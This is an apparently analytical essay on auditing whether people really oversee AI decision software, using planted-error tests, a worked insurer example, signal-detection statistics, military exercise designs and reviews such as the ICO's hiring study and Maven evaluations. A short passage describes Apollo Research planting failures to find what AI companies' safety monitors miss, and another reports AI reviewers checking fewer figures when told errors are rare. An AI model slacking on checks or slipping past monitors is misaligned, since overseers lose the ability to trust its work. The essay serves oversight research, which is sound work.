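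These experiments estimate an average. They can't establish whether the reviewer of claim 4471 would have paid if the software had recommended payment, because the reviewer can't see the claim for the first time under both recommendations. Reversing recommendations on live claims would also be wrong unless the software holds every outcome until someone has corrected it, because a claimant could lose money. Using closed claims avoids this risk. In a live military operation, a false recommendation or the removal of a true warning could get someone killed.

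### Planting errors: two reviewers compared

A seeded-error test mixes cases whose recommendations are known to be wrong with ordinary ones. Someone first establishes the right answer independently, then plants the error and keeps an untouched copy of the case. The software must stop the planted case from taking effect whatever the reviewer does.

Suppose two reviewers each see the same 200 flagged claims. Independent assessors have established that 40 of the proposed refusals are wrong and 160 are right.

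| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals overturned | 28 of 40 (70%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| 95% interval for that share | 55% to 82% | 7% to 29% |
| Right refusals overturned | 2 of 160 (1%) | 24 of 160 (15%) |
| All refusals overturned | 30 of 200 (15%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Claims settled correctly | 186 (93%) | 142 (71%) |

A manager could not tell the two apart by override rate alone. B overturns right and wrong refusals equally often, so B's choices are unrelated to the right answer. The insurer would do better without B, since approving every refusal would settle 80% of the claims correctly. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight, and recommends combining such figures with reviews of individual cases.

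*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. Here those rates are 15% and 20%, which would raise no concern about either reviewer. The paper's other indicator, the share of planted faults that a reviewer catches, does distinguish between them. The paper also claims that an operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate "is not reviewing". This is too strong, because a very accurate model may make no errors for a month, and even a perfect reviewer would then have nothing to override.

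The intervals for A and B are far apart, so 40 planted errors are enough to tell the two reviewers apart. Ten would not have been enough, because if A had caught 7 and B had caught 2, the intervals would have overlapped, at 40% to 89% and 6% to 51%. Detecting smaller differences takes many more errors. With 100 planted errors, the interval around a 70% catch rate is still 60% to 78%. The auditor would need about 290 errors per reviewer to have an 80% chance of telling a reviewer who catches 70% from one who catches 80%. Even a reviewer who caught all 40 planted errors might have a true catch rate of only 91%.

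The test needs correct cases as well. A reviewer who overturned everything would catch all 40 errors, which is why Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend recording false alarms as well as misses. They combine the two in a standard index from signal detection theory,

*d*′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of false alarms),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A scores about 2.8 and B scores 0. In Gan and Gan's illustration, a test with 100 error cases and 100 clean ones measures *d*′ with a standard error of about 0.25. Raising the number of clean cases to 400 lowers it to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases when false alarms are rare.

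At 4.3 minutes a claim, 200 test claims would take each reviewer more than 14 hours, so the insurer would have to spread them over several months. The result would apply only to the kinds of error the insurer planted. A reviewer who spots wrong dates may still fail to notice that the summary left out a letter.

Gan and Gan also propose testing the same people with and without the software, because good results with it may hide a loss of skill that matters when the software fails. In an observational study they cite, doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI came into use, though different patients or less effort could also explain the drop.

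### Exercises in place of live military tests

The EDPS checklist recommends planting anomalies regularly, but only when this doesn't harm operators' performance or affect anybody. A live targeting cell can hardly meet that condition. Forces might strike a planted target if the safeguard failed, and even one removed in time takes attention away from real targets. Varying the system's recommendations raises the same problem, so both tests have to be done in exercises instead.

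Nuclear power provides a model. According to Gan and Gan, licensed US reactor operators take an operating test every year and practise responding to specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. An operator who works too few shifts in a quarter must complete 40 supervised hours before returning to normal duty.

An army could test a targeting cell by giving it old imagery on the platform it uses in operations and planting 40 bad targets among 200. Some of the bad targets would be sites where a school has opened since the target record was made. The army could run the exercise once with ample time and once at wartime speed. The Scarlet Dragon exercises might be a convenient place to do this, since soldiers already use Maven there.

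Participants in an exercise know that nobody will die, and their commander may not demand more targets as insistently as one in a war would. Records of real decisions can help an auditor judge how much these differences matter. If officers spend ten minutes on each target in the exercise but ninety seconds in operations, the share of errors they caught in the exercise probably overstates the share they catch in war.

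### Reviewers who learn the test

People often object that reviewers learn to satisfy whatever measure is used to audit them. If the insurer demanded a 15% override rate, B could meet it by choosing overrides at random. If planted errors always involved dates, reviewers would check the dates and skip the rest. They might also learn to recognise planted files by formatting oddities, and check less carefully once they had found that day's planted file.

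Careful design can partly prevent reviewers from gaming the test. If auditors base the planted errors on the insurer's own past mistakes and keep changing the type, the easiest way to score well may be to read the files, which is what the job requires. Counting false alarms removes the reward for overturning every decision. Keeping individual scores out of decisions about pay and discipline also helps.

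An auditor can measure how much the test itself changes behaviour. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, compares neutral conditions with ones that announce an audit. The insurer could do the same with people by telling a random half of its reviewers that this week's queue contains planted errors. If those reviewers caught 70% of the errors and the others caught 40%, the lower figure would better reflect ordinary work. The gap would suggest that reviewers can catch more errors but normally lack the time or don't make the effort.

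How often errors are planted could also affect the result. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers checked drafts that sometimes contained one wrong figure. They checked more when told that errors were common. When told that the error rate was 3% when it was really 30%, they looked up about seven fewer figures on average. The paper states that this is not direct evidence about people, but human reviewers who find a planted error in every fifth file might well become more careful than usual. Planting errors at a realistic rate avoids this but requires many files if the model is accurate. At a rate of 2%, a test with 40 errors needs 2,000 files.

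The objection still holds for failures that nobody has imagined, because nobody can plant them. Auditors also have to read samples of real cases, and *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests near-miss reports and checks on whether reviewers could change outcomes.

### What each auditor can get at

| Auditor | What it can usually obtain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testers | Screens, logs, models and staff time | Their managers may care more about speed |
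| Inspectors general | Records and staff, by law | The results may be secret, and the government can dismiss them |
| Regulators | Records from the organisations they supervise | Civilian regulators seldom cover military targeting |
| Legislatures | Testimony and reports, with power over budgets | They depend heavily on what officials tell them |
| Outside researchers | Published records, outcomes and volunteers | They rarely see what was on the screen |

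Internal testers are the only auditors on this list who can easily run all four methods, so their independence matters a great deal. The Pentagon has a separate office that oversees the testing of new weapons. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 civilian posts to 30. It was back up to 45 by September, but the number of programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had been cancelled or had finished testing. Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that even with fewer programs, the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

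The Pentagon's inspector general has a statutory right of access to people and materials, and can open an investigation without a request. However, the previous inspector general was suddenly dismissed in 2025, and Just Security describes concerns that the office may not be politically independent under the successor.

Legislators can know surprisingly little about how the military uses AI. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*, which concerned the strikes on Iran, Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, said he was confident that there was a human in the loop. That may be right, but it would be equally true of reviewer B. Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI in September 2026. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy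 groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon.

Outside researchers mostly work from outcomes such as deaths and strikes, as Shabibi (2026) did for Somalia in *Maven's dawn*. These outcomes can be evidence about a whole campaign, but not about whether an officer looked at an image before approving a target.

### Reviews completed in 2025 and 2026

The clearest completed review concerns hiring. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from more than 30 employers that agreed to talk to it. Most said their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed candidates' scores and chose who went through. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* found that, in practice, these employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The regulator frequently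 saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers. In its case study, a manager reads the applications marked green but glances at the red ones before rejecting them, so only the green candidates get a human decision.

The ICO examined employers' practices but didn't plant errors, so its review doesn't measure how many bad scores managers would catch. Employers that volunteer may also be more careful than others, so the problem could be more common elsewhere. The review led the ICO to order some employers to fix their practices, and 16 companies had acted on its recommendations by the end of March, according to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026).

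According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the ICO's draft guidance would require meaningful human involvement in every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks would not be enough. Sampling can still test whether managers look at candidates marked red, but it can't replace their review of each one.

AI companies have had outsiders test their software monitors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, a safety organisation, planted failures in records of real agents' work to see what Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's equivalent would miss. The paper argues that companies should measure the whole process, including how reliably human reviewers catch what the monitors miss. Anthropic came close to doing this for users when it tested dangerous commands on 1,053 paid testers, but it was testing its own product.

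No completed audit of human oversight in military systems is public. The closest is the *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, which the Pentagon's inspector general and the agency's own completed in February 2026. According to DefenseScoop, its stated aim was to assess how effectively the agency had integrated Maven into its work and supplied the technology to the military. That might include how analysts check the software's detections, but the report and its one recommendation are classified, and the Pentagon's inspector general offers no redacted version.

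More may follow. In May the DoW OIG announced an evaluation of how Southern Command, which covers Latin America, chooses its targets. The DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a June memo, opened a check on whether officials had carried out earlier recommendations, including the one on Maven. The inspector general did publish a redacted version of its *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026), but that report covers a plan to reduce civilian harm, not how people review AI output.

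*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2 November 2026) lists questions for legislators to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Eight months after the war with Iran began, legislators still had to ask for basic facts. There are no public figures for how many of Maven's recommendations people rejected, how long officers had to approve them, or what share of planted errors officers catch. The number of rejections alone would reveal little about whether people really decided, since A and B rejected the same number. The Pentagon could publish the share of planted errors that officers caught in an exercise without disclosing a real target, though it might have to withhold the types of error to keep an enemy from learning which decoys work.
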